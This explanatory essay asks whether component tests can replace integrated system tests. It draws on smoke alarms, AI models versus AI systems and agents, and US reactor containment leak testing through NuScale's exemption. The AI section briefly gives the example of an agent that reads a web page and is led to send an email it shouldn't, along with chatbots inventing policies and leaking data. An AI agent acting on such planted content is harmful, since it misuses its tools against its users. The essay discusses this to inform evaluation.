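# Can Tests of Components Replace Tests of the Whole System? Reactor Containments and AI Evaluation

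## What is the difference between testing the parts and testing the whole?

Component testing and integrated testing are two ways to find out whether a system with several parts will do its job. A component test checks one part by itself, while an integrated test checks the assembled system in or near the conditions in which it must work. Engineers use both on aircraft, software and power stations. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice, because the products the public uses combine a trained model with a good deal of other software.

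Testing parts is usually cheaper and safer, and it shows where a fault lies. A technician can check a fire alarm's siren on a workbench in a minute, but fully testing whether the alarm gets a family out of a burning house would require a real fire. However, some failures arise only when the parts work together, and tests of the parts can miss them. When the full test is expensive or dangerous, someone has to decide how far good results on the parts can substitute for testing the whole.

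### A smoke alarm, part by part

A simple home fire alarm might have a smoke detector in the kitchen, a wire that runs upstairs, and a siren outside the bedrooms. Its job is to wake the family in time for them to leave. The detector, the wire and the siren are its components, meaning parts that someone can test separately. An interface is a point where one component passes pressure, data, instructions or control to another. This alarm has two interfaces, the terminals where the detector puts its signal on the wire and the terminals where the wire delivers it to the siren.

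An electrician could test each component alone. She could blow smoke into the detector and check for a voltage at its terminals, measure the resistance of the wire, and run the siren from a bench power supply to see how loud it is. In each test the rest of the system is absent or has a substitute, as when the power supply replaces the detector and the wire. For an integrated test, she would blow smoke into the detector in the kitchen and go upstairs to listen for the siren.

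All three components can pass their tests and the system can still fail to sound an alarm, for example if the detector sends short pulses and the siren sounds only on a steady voltage. The alarm maker Kidde warns customers of a real version of this problem. Independent laboratories certify its alarms only in the combinations they have tested together, and in a set of mixed brands the signals "may not transmit or synchronize as designed". Kidde has a commercial reason to discourage rival brands, and it gives no figures on how often mixed sets fail. Under its warranty, a failure to communicate with another maker's alarm does not count as a product defect. In a sense that is fair, since both alarms may be working exactly as their makers intended.

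A system-level failure occurs when the system does not do what it must do as a whole, whatever the cause. An interaction failure is a system-level failure that occurs even though every component meets its own specification. A flat battery in the detector causes an ordinary system-level failure, which a component test would find, whereas the mismatched signal causes an interaction failure. Components can also fail without causing a system-level failure. For example, if one of a house's two sirens fails, the other may still wake everybody.

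Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety engineers pay too little attention to interaction failures. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that losses in which every component works as designed are becoming more common and more important, largely because of software. Software does not wear out, but it sometimes does what its developers intended inside a system where that behaviour is unsafe. In an explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, features that designers had deliberately included in the control software made the reaction harder for the operators to control.

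The sociologist Charles Perrow described a related, older idea, "system accidents", in which several independent failures combine in ways that nobody predicted. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) points out that accidents can also happen when no component has failed. Component tests can find broken parts that contribute to Perrow's accidents, but they can't find interaction failures in the strict sense, because those involve no broken parts.

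Whether a failure counts as an interaction failure depends on what the specifications cover. If the siren's specification had required it to sound on a pulsed signal, the siren would have failed on the bench, and the interaction failure would have been a component failure. Much engineering consists of turning interaction failures into component failures, but this only works for mismatches that somebody has thought of. It also needs written specifications, which AI models mostly lack. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the lack of explicit specifications in machine learning makes errors of this kind even harder to predict.

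It is also easy to mistake a test of some components, such as pressing the button on a smoke alarm, for a test of the whole system. According to the First Alert Store's *Home Safety Tips*, the beep shows only that the battery and the horn work, not that an old sensor still detects smoke.

The sleepers are at the other end of the system. Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard (2020), in *Optimizing smoke alarm signals*, played alarms at 85 decibels, measured at the pillow, to 150 adults in deep sleep. The high-pitched tone found in many homes woke them in a median of 2 seconds. In the team's earlier study of children aged 5 to 12, the median for the same type of alarm was more than 300 seconds, so at least half of the children were still asleep after five minutes. A low-pitched tone woke children in a median of 4 seconds. A high-pitched alarm could therefore pass every loudness test, and an integrated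 test with adult volunteers, and still fail to wake young children. Whoever designs an integrated test has to decide what belongs to the whole system, which usually includes the people who depend on it.

### Replacing the integrated test, postponing it, or explaining its result

A proposal to rely on component tests may mean that they could replace the integrated test, that they could allow engineers to run it less often, or that they could only locate faults that the integrated test has already found. People often shift from one of these claims to another, although each needs its own evidence.

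Replacement is by far the most demanding, because it requires component tests to catch every system-level failure that matters. A component test against a specification cannot, by definition, catch an interaction failure. Dropping the integrated test therefore requires a further argument that interaction failures cannot happen in the system or are too rare to matter. By default, fire codes for large buildings do not allow such an argument to replace the integrated test. *Integrated Fire Protection and Life Safety System Testing* (2026), a design bulletin from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a kitchen hood's fire-suppression system and a fire alarm panel that each pass their acceptance tests. Without an integrated test, nothing guarantees that the suppression system, when it goes off, will signal the panel.

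Running the integrated test less often is a more modest proposal. It needs evidence that the failures component tests miss develop slowly, or that people can tolerate the risk in the meantime. The rule that UCSF applies to high-rise buildings works this way. Testers run the integrated test before anyone occupies the building, then at least every ten years unless an approved plan sets a different interval. They must also repeat it in existing buildings when someone adds or modifies a connected system, or changes the site's software. The reasoning seems to be that an interface that has worked once will mostly keep working until somebody changes something. A similar rule for AI products would probably require very frequent integrated tests, since developers keep changing models, instructions and tools.

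Locating faults is the least controversial use of component tests. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends component-level tests for a system that has underperformed. If an AI assistant leaks private data, the evaluators should find out whether the leak happens while the assistant is using a tool or in its final output, because the answer determines whether to repair the safeguards on the tool, the output filter or the instructions. But if the failure comes from how the components interact, every component passes and the tests don't locate the fault. The electrician would then have to connect the detector directly to the siren and test the interface itself.

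Evidence that component tests are useful can easily be mistaken for evidence that they can replace integrated tests. Suppose component tests caught 95 of the 100 faults ever found in a building. That is a good reason to keep running them, and it may justify running integrated tests less often. Whether it justifies replacing integrated tests depends on the other five faults. If those would have kept the alarm silent in a fire, the 95 per cent catch rate does not justify replacement.

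### Detecting a failure, estimating its rate, ruling it out

The evidence a test must supply also depends on what people want from it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluation as a way to learn whether failures occur, how often, and under which conditions. People often also want the stronger assurance that a particular failure will not happen.

Detecting a fault is easiest. If the siren stays silent in one trial, the system has a fault, even if the siren sounds in every later trial. A single pass is much weaker evidence that the system works.

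To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs many trials in conditions that resemble real use. If the alarm fails in 6 of 200 such trials, the best simple estimate of its failure rate is 3 per cent. The tester can also estimate a rate for the whole system by combining component results according to a rule, which is called decomposed testing. If the detector, the wire and the siren each work 99 per cent of the time, multiplication gives 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent for the alarm. This assumes that the three fail independently and that nothing goes wrong at the interfaces between them, and both assumptions need checking.

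Passing tests alone can never rule a failure out. Suppose an alarm works in all of *n* independent trials. The highest failure rate *p* compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. Showing this way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Ruling a failure out therefore also requires an argument about how the system works.

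AI safety testing often needs this strongest kind of assurance. *NLG Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on systems that generate text, explains that developers can measure average performance on a representative sample, but safety concerns worst cases and deliberate attacks, so evaluators have to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including odd cases that are hard to predict. The 3/*n* calculation doesn't help here because it assumes that the trials resemble what will happen in use, while an attacker chooses the input most likely to cause a failure.

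### Parts and wholes in AI

For AI, people disagree even about where the parts begin and end. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model, and found that many left the boundary between model and system ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that determines how a computer applies them. A system consists of one or more models, a way to take in inputs and deliver outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

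On this definition, the model does not include the standing instructions a developer gives it or a database of documents it can search. For testing purposes, a filter that screens inputs or outputs is a component whether it contains a trained model or is a list of rules.

The distinction matters in law too. The European Union's AI Act places different duties on the providers of models and of systems, and under its Recital 97 a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them because the components they had added had led the underlying model to produce it.

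Many AI products are now agents, which pursue a task over many steps by acting and reacting to the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. For simplicity, "scaffold" here means all the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and the ability to act.

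An agent's parts constantly pass text and data to one another, so it has many interfaces. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists user input, tool use, execution, communication between agents, and interaction with the environment. It also notes that many benchmarks (standard test sets) still test a single boundary, while real failures cross several. For example, two tools can each be harmless by themselves, but an agent might read a web page with one and, because of what it read, send an email it shouldn't with the other.

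What counts as the whole can vary, since the same agent is a whole system to the company that sells it and a component in a network of cooperating agents. Reid and colleagues advise evaluators to test such a network as a system, but acknowledge that this is difficult. Agents and the links between them may change during deployment, so it is hard to define the system. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so evaluators have to repeat each run many times.

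The whole system includes its users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that safety evaluations mostly examine isolated prompts and responses, but safety in practice depends on who is using the system and for what purpose.

Model evaluation assesses a trained model against set criteria, and system evaluation does the same for the assembled product. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-parking car. A good score for the model that recognises objects does not make the car safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

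The same weakness can do different damage in a model and in a system built on it. Singapore AISI explains that a model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, whereas a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may issue the wrong refund. Testing only the model can understate or overstate the system's risk, because tools can make a system more dangerous than its model and a good filter can make it safer.

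*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's answers change with how it is accessed and whether it can search the web. Testers often connect through a programming interface that ordinary users never see, so they cannot assume that the consumer product will behave the same way.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model is not safe or unsafe in itself. They think making a model that nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as making a computer that nobody can use for bad ends. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment.

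The reply seems right about where to put safeguards, but where to test them is a separate question. A developer can put a safeguard in the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but may need an integrated test to learn whether the model still refuses when it has tools, long instructions and a persistent user.

A reactor containment is the sealed building that would hold in radioactive gas during an accident. Plant operators measure leakage at individual seals and valves, and at longer intervals they pressurise the entire building and measure how much air escapes. Operators have decades of results from both kinds of test on the same buildings, including a case in which the whole-building test found a leak that a local test had missed. No comparable record exists for AI agents, and Reid and colleagues find that real-world data on agent failures is still scarce.

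## How is a reactor containment tested, in parts and as a whole?

Pipes and cables run through the walls of a reactor containment, staff go in and out by air-locks, and heavy equipment comes in by a hatch. Engineers call each of these openings a penetration, and they make the containment much harder to keep airtight. Most of the pipes have isolation valves that must close in an accident, usually two in series so that gas would have to get past both.

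A typical American pressurised-water reactor, where high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid, has about 90 penetrations, according to Kauffman's *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (2002), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A typical boiling-water reactor, where the water boils in the reactor itself, has about 175. These counts seem to leave out penetrations for electrical cables. *Performance-Based Containment Leak-Test Program* (Dey, Skoblar and colleagues, 1995) lists 92 penetrations for pipes and another 129 for cables at the North Anna power station in Virginia.

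No building of this size is perfectly airtight, so each plant has an allowable leakage rate, L_a. This is the largest share of the containment's air, by weight, that may escape in 24 hours at accident pressure, the highest pressure the building is expected to reach after a large pipe break. L_a is typically 0.1 per cent a day for pressurised-water reactors and 1 per cent for boiling-water reactors, whose containments are usually much smaller.

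The limit depends on the radiation dose that people outside would receive. Engineers assume an accident that melts much of the reactor core, account for the local weather, and work out how much gas could escape without giving someone at the edge of the site more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body in the first two hours. Similar dose limits apply to the thyroid gland and to people living farther away. Plants usually adopt a lower L_a than the calculation allows. At North Anna it is 304 cubic feet of air an hour, measured at ordinary pressure, or roughly a bathtub of air every minute.

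### Measuring the whole building

NRC's *Appendix J to Part 50*, the American rule on containment leakage, took effect in March 1973. Its original requirements survive as Option A. Since 1995, operators have been able to choose Option B instead, which allows longer intervals between tests for containments and components with good records. Both options require the same three kinds of test. The Type A test is called the integrated test because it measures leakage from the whole containment.

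Inspectors first examine the building's surfaces, inside and out. If they find structural deterioration, the operator must deal with it before the test. Under Option A, nobody may repair or adjust anything else between the start of the inspection and the test, so that the test measures the building as it is.

Operators then put the plant, as nearly as they can, into the state that would follow a large pipe break. The isolation valves close by their normal mechanism, and nobody may tighten them afterwards. Operators drain and vent the pipes that would be open to the building's air in an accident, since water left in a pipe could keep air from reaching a leaking valve. Pipes that would be full of water in an accident, such as those that cool the containment, can stay full, and systems that keep the shut-down reactor safe keep running.

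Even so, the test only partly imitates an accident. It uses compressed air, whereas an accident would fill the building with hot steam. The foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Containment System Leakage Testing Requirements* (2002), the industry standard for these tests, says they simulate "some of the conditions" of an accident.

Under the American Nuclear Society's 2020 edition, staff walk through the building before pressurising it to check for people, aerosol cans, unvented containers, and large amounts of wood or insulation, presumably because air trapped in these materials could seep out and disturb the measurement. Compressors then raise the building to accident pressure, and the engineers wait about four hours for the air to settle.

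They cannot weigh the air, so they calculate its mass from the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's mass to its pressure, volume and temperature:

*m* = (*P* − *p*) × *V* / (*R* × *T*)

Here *m* is the mass of dry air, *P* the total pressure, *p* the part of the pressure due to water vapour, *V* the volume of air in the building, *R* the gas constant for dry air, and *T* the mean temperature in kelvin. The engineers subtract *p* because moisture can evaporate or condense inside the building without any air crossing the wall. Dey and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which engineers measure pressure at one point, temperature at 18 to 24 points and humidity at several. The engineers weight each temperature by the volume of air around its sensor.

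The engineers repeat the calculation for up to 24 hours, plot the masses against time and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the leakage rate. If a containment holds 100,000 kilograms of air and the line falls by 2.5 kilograms an hour, it loses 60 kilograms a day, or 0.060 per cent. To allow for scatter in the readings, the engineers report the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, which is a little higher than the slope.

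The leakage is hard to measure because it is so small. At the Gentilly-2 reactor in Quebec, where the accident pressure is 124 kilopascals above atmospheric, a leak of 0.5 per cent a day would lower the pressure by only about 0.38 kilopascals in eight hours. Temperature is a bigger problem because the calculated mass of air is inversely proportional to it. Near 300 K (27°C), an error of 0.3 K in the mean temperature changes the calculated mass by 0.1 per cent, which is a full day's allowable leakage for a typical pressurised-water reactor.

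A constant error does little harm, because it shifts every point on the line by the same proportion. An error that grows during the test is more harmful. Suppose a corner of the building far from any sensor cools overnight, and by morning the sensors overstate the mean temperature by 0.3 K. The engineers would then calculate that the building had leaked a day's allowance of air, even if it had lost none. If the corner warmed instead, the error could hide a real leak.

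The engineers therefore finish by checking the instruments against a known leak. They let air out at a measured rate, calculate the total leakage again, and see whether it has risen by that rate. Under Option A the result must agree to within 0.25 L_a. If L_a is 0.100 per cent a day, the first result was 0.060 and the added leak is 0.100, the second result should be 0.160, and anything from 0.135 to 0.185 is acceptable. If the difference is larger, the engineers must find out why, correct the problem and repeat the check.

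The check shows that the instruments respond properly to a leak. It would not reveal a steady drift that distorted both measurements equally, because subtracting one result from the other would cancel it.

### Measuring the seals and valves

Type B and Type C tests are component tests. Type B covers seals, gaskets, airlocks and electrical penetrations, and Type C covers isolation valves. In a typical Type C test, technicians close the valve by its normal mechanism, fill the section of pipe next to it with air or nitrogen at accident pressure, and wait about 15 minutes for the temperature to settle. They can then time how fast the pressure falls, but most plants prefer to feed in just enough gas to keep the pressure steady and read the flow from a meter. With the right kind of meter, this method needs no correction for temperature or volume, so it avoids the main difficulty of the Type A test.

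The reading usually takes another 15 minutes, although a test on a large pipe can last 8 to 16 hours or more. The gas must push on the valve in the same direction as it would in an accident, unless the operator can show that testing in the opposite direction gives an equivalent or stricter result.

Local tests have limits too. Dey and colleagues report that North Anna's equipment could measure leaks of up to about 257 cubic feet an hour, which is 85 per cent of L_a for the whole building. The plant recorded anything larger as "indeterminate". The local tests, Types B and C, also cover only the places engineers have set up for local testing, and do not measure leakage through the containment's own walls and welds. Only the Type A test includes that leakage.

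The rules for air-locks also distinguish between testing a part and testing the whole. When operators open an air-lock while the containment has to be airtight, they must test it within three days, and if its doors have testable seals they may test only those. But under Option A, they must also pressurise the entire air-lock every six months, and they may not substitute the seal test for this.

The original schedule required a Type A test of the building before the reactor first operated, then three in every ten years at roughly equal intervals. Operators had to run Type B and C tests at least every two years, during refuelling shutdowns or, for Type B, at other convenient times. Kauffman attributes these frequencies to conservative engineering judgement. Operators who choose Option B can now wait up to 15 years between Type A tests if their containment has a good record.

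### Limits, and valves in series

Under Option A, the Type A result must be below 0.75 L_a, and the combined leakage from all Type B and C tests must be below 0.60 L_a. For a containment with an L_a of 0.10 per cent a day, the limits are 0.075 and 0.060 per cent a day. Leaks through separate penetrations add up, so the operator can sum the local results.

Air leaking through two valves in series has to pass through both, so together they cannot leak more than the tighter valve would by itself. If one would leak 0.030 per cent a day and the other 0.050, the pair cannot leak more than 0.030. The NRC's *Containment Integrated Leak Rate Tests* (Information Notice 85-71, 1985) therefore has operators count the smaller figure, the minimum pathway leakage, when they work out what a repair has changed. If technicians test both valves at once by pressurising the pipe between them, they learn only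 the combined leakage, and they count half of it. Half the total can never be less than the smaller leak, so this errs on the safe side. For valves in parallel, they add the two figures.

Minimum pathway leakage is a fair estimate only if both valves close. Butler (2007) submitted the industry guideline for Option B to the NRC for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association. It requires the sum of minimum pathway leakages to stay below the limit of 0.60 L_a whenever the containment has to be working. After repairs, the sum of the larger leakages, one from each path, must also be within that limit, which amounts to assuming that the tighter valve in each path fails to close.

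### Adding the repairs back in

Operators usually run the local tests first and repair what they find before pressurising the building, because one bad valve could spoil a Type A test that takes days. The Type A test therefore measures a repaired building, which may be much tighter than it was while the reactor was running. The as-found leakage rate is the rate before any repair, and the as-left rate is the rate afterwards. To get an as-found figure for the whole containment, engineers have to add the leakage that the repairs removed to the Type A result.

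Suppose L_a is 0.10 per cent a day and the Type A test, run after repairs, gives 0.060 per cent. Earlier in the same shutdown, technicians repaired two valves in series on one pipe, with these results in per cent a day:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inner valve | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Outer valve | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Path through both (smaller figure) | 0.030 | 0.005 |

The repairs reduced the leakage through the pipe by 0.030 − 0.005 = 0.025, so the as-found leakage of the containment is 0.060 + 0.025 = 0.085 per cent a day. This is above the limit of 0.075, so the containment fails its Type A test under the original rule, even though the leakage measured in the test, 0.060, was well below the limit.

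According to Dey and colleagues, utilities in the 1970s and early 1980s seldom worked out as-found leakage rates from local tests. When a Type A test revealed a leak, they repaired or isolated it and extended the test until the containment passed. In 1985, after reviewing tests at the San Onofre, Kewaunee and Monticello plants, the NRC warned that many utilities were misinterpreting the relationship between the local and integrated tests.

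During a refuelling shutdown in 1982 at Big Rock Point, a reactor in Michigan, local tests found several valves leaking excessively. The operator repaired them, ran the Type A test and reported that the containment had passed. NRC staff added the leakage from the local tests to the Type A result, because the plant had not been back in service between the two sets of tests, and concluded that the containment had failed. It had also failed in 1977. After two consecutive failures, a plant had to repeat the Type A test at every refuelling, or about every 18 months if that came sooner, until it passed twice in a row.

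The operator of Kewaunee, in Wisconsin, argued that the tests were separate events on separate schedules. This argument had some merit, since the NRC did not require the correction if the plant had spent some time in normal service between the local tests and the Type A test. The repaired valves would then have had a chance to deteriorate, so the Type A test would measure them in their working condition. But Kewaunee had made its repairs just before the Type A test. The NRC staff replied that this defeated part of the test's purpose, which was to find out the containment's condition after a period of operation. Similarly, testing a smoke alarm just after replacing its battery shows that it works now, but not whether it would have worked the night before.

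The NRC acknowledged that when leaking valves cause such a failure, better maintenance and testing of the valves might do more good than more Type A tests. An operator could apply for an exemption on that basis.

The calculation now also matters less to the schedule. Under the guideline that Butler submitted, operators still add back the savings from repairs to judge whether the containment was fit for service. But to decide when the next Type A test is due, they use a "performance leakage rate", which leaves out those savings and must be below 1.0 L_a. In the example this rate would be 0.060 per cent, assuming that every other path was open to the test pressure, so the same containment would pass easily. Leaving out the savings is reasonable if the Type A test mainly checks the building's structure, as the guideline treats it, because the local tests already track the valves.

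### What the tests cost

Dey and colleagues put the cost of a Type A test at about $1.89 million in the mid-1990s. Of this, $1.5 million was for electricity to replace the plant's lost output, at $300,000 a day for five days. Preparing the plant and restoring it afterwards took about 3,500 hours of labor, costing $122,500, and hiring compressors and a test coordinator cost another $100,000. The remaining $165,000 was for the local tests that had to be done first.

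That $165,000 was the estimated cost of a complete set of Type B and C tests. The estimate assumes that a typical Type C test takes three people eight hours, plus 12 hours of support from other staff, and that an average plant has 110 penetrations that need this test. Estimates from individual plants varied widely. North Anna reported 2,500 hours of work for a full set, while Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi that used contractors, reported about 20,000.

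Type A tests cost more than local tests mainly because they keep the plant idle. Hardly any other work can go on inside the containment during a Type A test, so it usually delays the restart, whereas technicians can run local tests during refuelling and maintenance. Excluding the local tests, a Type A test cost about $1.7 million, so three in ten years cost roughly $5.2 million. Five full sets of local tests, the minimum under the original schedule for the same period, cost about $0.8 million.

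Workers, though, receive more radiation from the local tests. According to one utility's figures, all staff combined received about 0.4 rem from a Type A test and 2.4 rem from a full set of local tests, which plants also ran more often.

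## Can the whole-containment test be dropped altogether?

Option B lets operators run Type A tests less often, but they still have to run them. NuScale Power, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, asked the NRC for permission never to run one. It proposed to rely on Type B and C tests, inspections, and a water-pressure test before each reactor entered service. The NRC eventually agreed for one design, after an argument partly about the purpose of the Type A test.

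A NuScale module has its core, pressuriser and two steam generators in a single reactor vessel, inside a compact steel cylinder that serves as the containment. A plant can have up to 12 modules, partly submerged in a shared pool. During operation the containment holds a partial vacuum and nobody goes inside. In an accident it would have to withstand far more pressure than a conventional containment building. Its design pressure is 1,100 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 75 atmospheres, while the accident pressure at Gentilly-2 is a little over two atmospheres.

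NuScale needed two exemptions because Appendix J requires operators to run the Type A test, and General Design Criterion 52 separately requires designers to make the test possible at the containment's design pressure. With only the Appendix J exemption, NuScale would still have had to equip its vessel for a test that operators did not have to run.

### NuScale's case

In a letter to the regulator, NuScale Power (2016) argued that its vessel has no openings that only a Type A test could check. The vessel has 40 penetrations, compared with the 221 for pipes and cables at North Anna. Each of the 40 is either a bolted flange, which technicians can check with a Type B test, or a welded pipe connection with isolation valves, which they can check with a Type C test. The vessel has no airlocks, flexible sleeves, resilient (rubber-like) seals, or thin instrument lines without isolation valves.

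The remaining place to check for leaks is the vessel wall. NuScale's containment is a welded steel vessel built to the same class of engineering code as a reactor vessel. The manufacturer fills it with water under pressure and rejects it if any leak is visible. Inspectors can later reach all of its inner and outer surfaces. In its formal request to the NRC, part of the *NuScale Standard Plant Design Certification Application* (2018), the company concluded that there are no unknown leakage paths, so engineers can calculate the total leakage from the Type B and C results.

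This is decomposed testing with a simple rule for combining the results. Total leakage is the local leaks plus whatever escapes through the wall, and NuScale sets the wall's share at zero. In a conventional plant, the Type A test checks the wall's share.

NuScale also argued that a Type A test would be infeasible on its vessel, even with design changes. Its staff had told the NRC in April 2016 that they could run one if necessary, but they changed their position by November, after an engineering study. The vessel could leak only about 0.226 cubic feet (roughly six litres) of air a minute, measured at ordinary pressure, while many large pressurised-water reactors have limits of around 5 cubic feet a minute. NuScale concluded that the test would need instruments at least 27 times more accurate than the usual ones. The sensors would have to stay in the vessel permanently and survive an accident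 without shedding debris, and the design changes would add penetrations that could leak.

Temperature was another difficulty. NuScale calculated that at 1,000 psi, an undetected 0.1°F rise in air temperature would raise the pressure by 0.179 psi. That is three times the pressure change that the largest allowable leak would cause, so it could hide such a leak.

These numbers are less decisive than they look. A Type A test measures the share of the air that escapes. By the ideal gas law, a 0.1°F error changes the calculated mass of air by about 0.018 per cent, whatever the containment's pressure. The NRC later certified the design with an L_a of 0.20 per cent a day, twice the typical share for a pressurised-water reactor, and at that rate the vessel would take about two hours to lose that much air. The threefold figure therefore seems to compare the temperature error with less than an hour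 of leakage. A single error of this size would matter much less in a 24-hour test.

NuScale's better argument is that engineers could not measure the temperature well. The reactor vessel would have to be part of the pressurised volume, but it has its own compartments and its air does not mix freely with the air around it. Temperature and humidity would vary from place to place, and there is little room for sensors. NRC staff later accepted that the design "presents challenges" to Type A testing, which is a weaker claim than saying the test is infeasible.

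### The lid that passed its local test

In a June 2016 letter that NuScale quotes, the NRC staff wrote that relying on design and analysis "without any testing or operational experience" was not a convincing basis for exempting a new and unique vessel. In October, after examining a draft of the application, they said the technical case was too weak for them even to accept the application for review. NuScale replied that it had never meant to rely on design and analysis alone, and pointed to its water test, local tests and inspections.

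The staff's other objection was harder to answer. They wrote that Type A tests also verify that the procedures for sealing flanged fittings "are correct and administered correctly". Workers open a NuScale containment at every refuelling and bolt it shut again, so a mistake in reassembly could cause a leak even if the vessel was tight when it left the factory.

The NRC's *Bulletin 78-09* (1978) describes an earlier case at Hatch 1, a boiling-water reactor in Georgia. On 1 April 1978, after refuelling, workers refitted the drywell head, the removable lid of the containment around the reactor. The lid passed its local leak test. Five days later, operators pressurised the whole containment for the Type A test, and air leaked heavily around the lid. They released the pressure and measured the joint with a feeler gauge, a thin metal strip for sizing gaps, before loosening the bolts. According to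 the bulletin, the gap was wider where the air had escaped. The gap was uneven even with the pressure off, so the bolts had probably not pulled the lid down evenly.

The local test missed this because it put a different load on the joint. A lid like this has two ring-shaped seals, one inside the other, and technicians test them by pumping gas into the narrow space between the seals. The gas presses only on the seals and a thin strip of metal. In an accident, or a Type A test, gas presses on the whole underside of the lid, which stretches the bolts and pulls the two faces of the joint apart.

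The Type A test pushes on a lid with far more force than the local test does. Suppose a lid is 10 metres across, the space between its seals is 1 centimetre wide, and the test pressure is 4 atmospheres above normal. In the local test, the gas pushes upwards on about 0.3 square metres, with a force equal to the weight of about 13 tonnes. In the Type A test, it pushes on about 79 square metres, with a force equal to the weight of about 3,200 tonnes. A joint can therefore hold in the local test and still open in the Type A test.

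NuScale conceded the point about the lid, agreeing in its letter that local tests should not be the only assurance for bolted closures that internal pressure tends to push open. But it disputed whether checking reassembly was ever a purpose of the Type A test.

### Leaks from work and leaks from age

NuScale's argument depends on distinguishing activity-based leaks from age-related ones. Activity-based leaks come from work on the plant, such as maintaining a valve, modifying a pipe or closing a hatch badly. In another notice, the NRC described equipment hatches that workers had closed improperly because they had no procedures for tightening and aligning them. On one hatch, eight of the twelve clamps were out of line. Age-related leaks develop slowly, for example through corrosion.

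According to NuScale, the Type A test is meant to find age-related leaks, while local tests and good procedures deal with activity-based ones. Its main evidence is that the interval between Type A tests does not depend on how often workers take closures apart, and that after the Hatch incident the NRC emphasised better procedures and maintenance instead of more frequent Type A tests. In its 2018 request, NuScale added that NRC and industry studies trace most Type A failures to leaks that local tests can detect, and that the documented exceptions, including the one at Hatch, resulted from maintenance.

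The point about the schedule is a good one for one-off slips. A plant that refuels every 18 months and runs a Type A test every 15 years checks only one reassembly in ten, so the test would find such a slip mainly by luck. But workers would repeat a faulty procedure at every refuelling, so even a rare Type A test would have a good chance of finding it. The staff had written about whether procedures were correct as well as whether workers followed them, and the schedule is a much weaker argument when the procedure itself is wrong.

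The dispute about purpose also matters less than it might seem. Whatever regulators intended when they set the interval, the Type A test found the leak at Hatch that the local test missed. To drop the Type A test, NuScale needed another way to find or prevent a leak like that.

### What the NRC granted

NuScale filed its application at the end of 2016, and the NRC accepted it for review in March 2017. The 2018 version of the exemption request included two measures directly relevant to the Hatch problem. Before a module first enters service, operators must fill the closed containment with water at design pressure, hold it there for 30 minutes, and find no visible leak at any joint. This loads the bolted flanges as a Type A test would. NuScale also committed to verifying the preload of the flange bolts, which is the tension that tightening gives them before pressure acts on the joint.

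It supported these measures with a calculation for all 21 bolted flanges. The NRC's safety evaluation, *Engineered Safety Features* (2020), gives the results for the water test and for two accidents, a valve opening by mistake and a pipe break. In both accidents the calculated gaps were very small at the inner surface and at or near zero at the outer one. In the water test they were slightly larger, on the order of a ten-thousandth of an inch, so the test seems to be at least as hard on the joints as the accidents would be. The staff concluded from the calculation and the water test that Type B results would reasonably represent how much the flanges would leak in an accident.

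This answers the Hatch problem better than the 2016 letter did, but not completely. The water test is done once, before the vessel enters service, so it cannot check how workers close the vessel ten years later. It also doesn't measure a leakage rate, and air can escape through gaps too small for water to leak visibly. After the first refuelling, confidence in the lid depends on the bolt checks, inspection of the bolts and seals, and a Type B test that does not push the lid upwards.

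The staff approved both exemptions in 2020. They gave five main grounds: the code-class vessel with its structural water test, access for inspection inside and out, inspection of the flanges opened at refuelling, testing of the joints before service, and Type B and C tests at every refuelling. They also counted the radiation dose workers would avoid without Type A tests. NuScale had answered the staff's worry about testing, but their worry about operating experience remained because no NuScale plant had operated by then.

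NRC (2023) then wrote the exemption into the regulation that certified the design, so any licensee that builds a plant under that certification is exempt from Type A tests. The proposed rule had listed only the exemption from the design criterion, and the NRC added the exemption from the test itself after a commenter pointed out the gap. NRC (2022) answered public comments from nine individuals and organisations. One of them, the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticised the analysis of reactor cooling and of crane accidents, but no commenter disputed that this vessel could do without the Type A test.

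The 2023 rule left one leakage question open. After an accident, operators might need to open isolation valves so that a monitoring system outside the containment can sample the gas for hydrogen and oxygen. The NRC did not have enough information to judge how much that system might leak, or whether radiation near the valves would let anyone close them by hand. An applicant who wants to build the plant must settle this. A Type A test would not have helped, since operators run it with the isolation valves closed.

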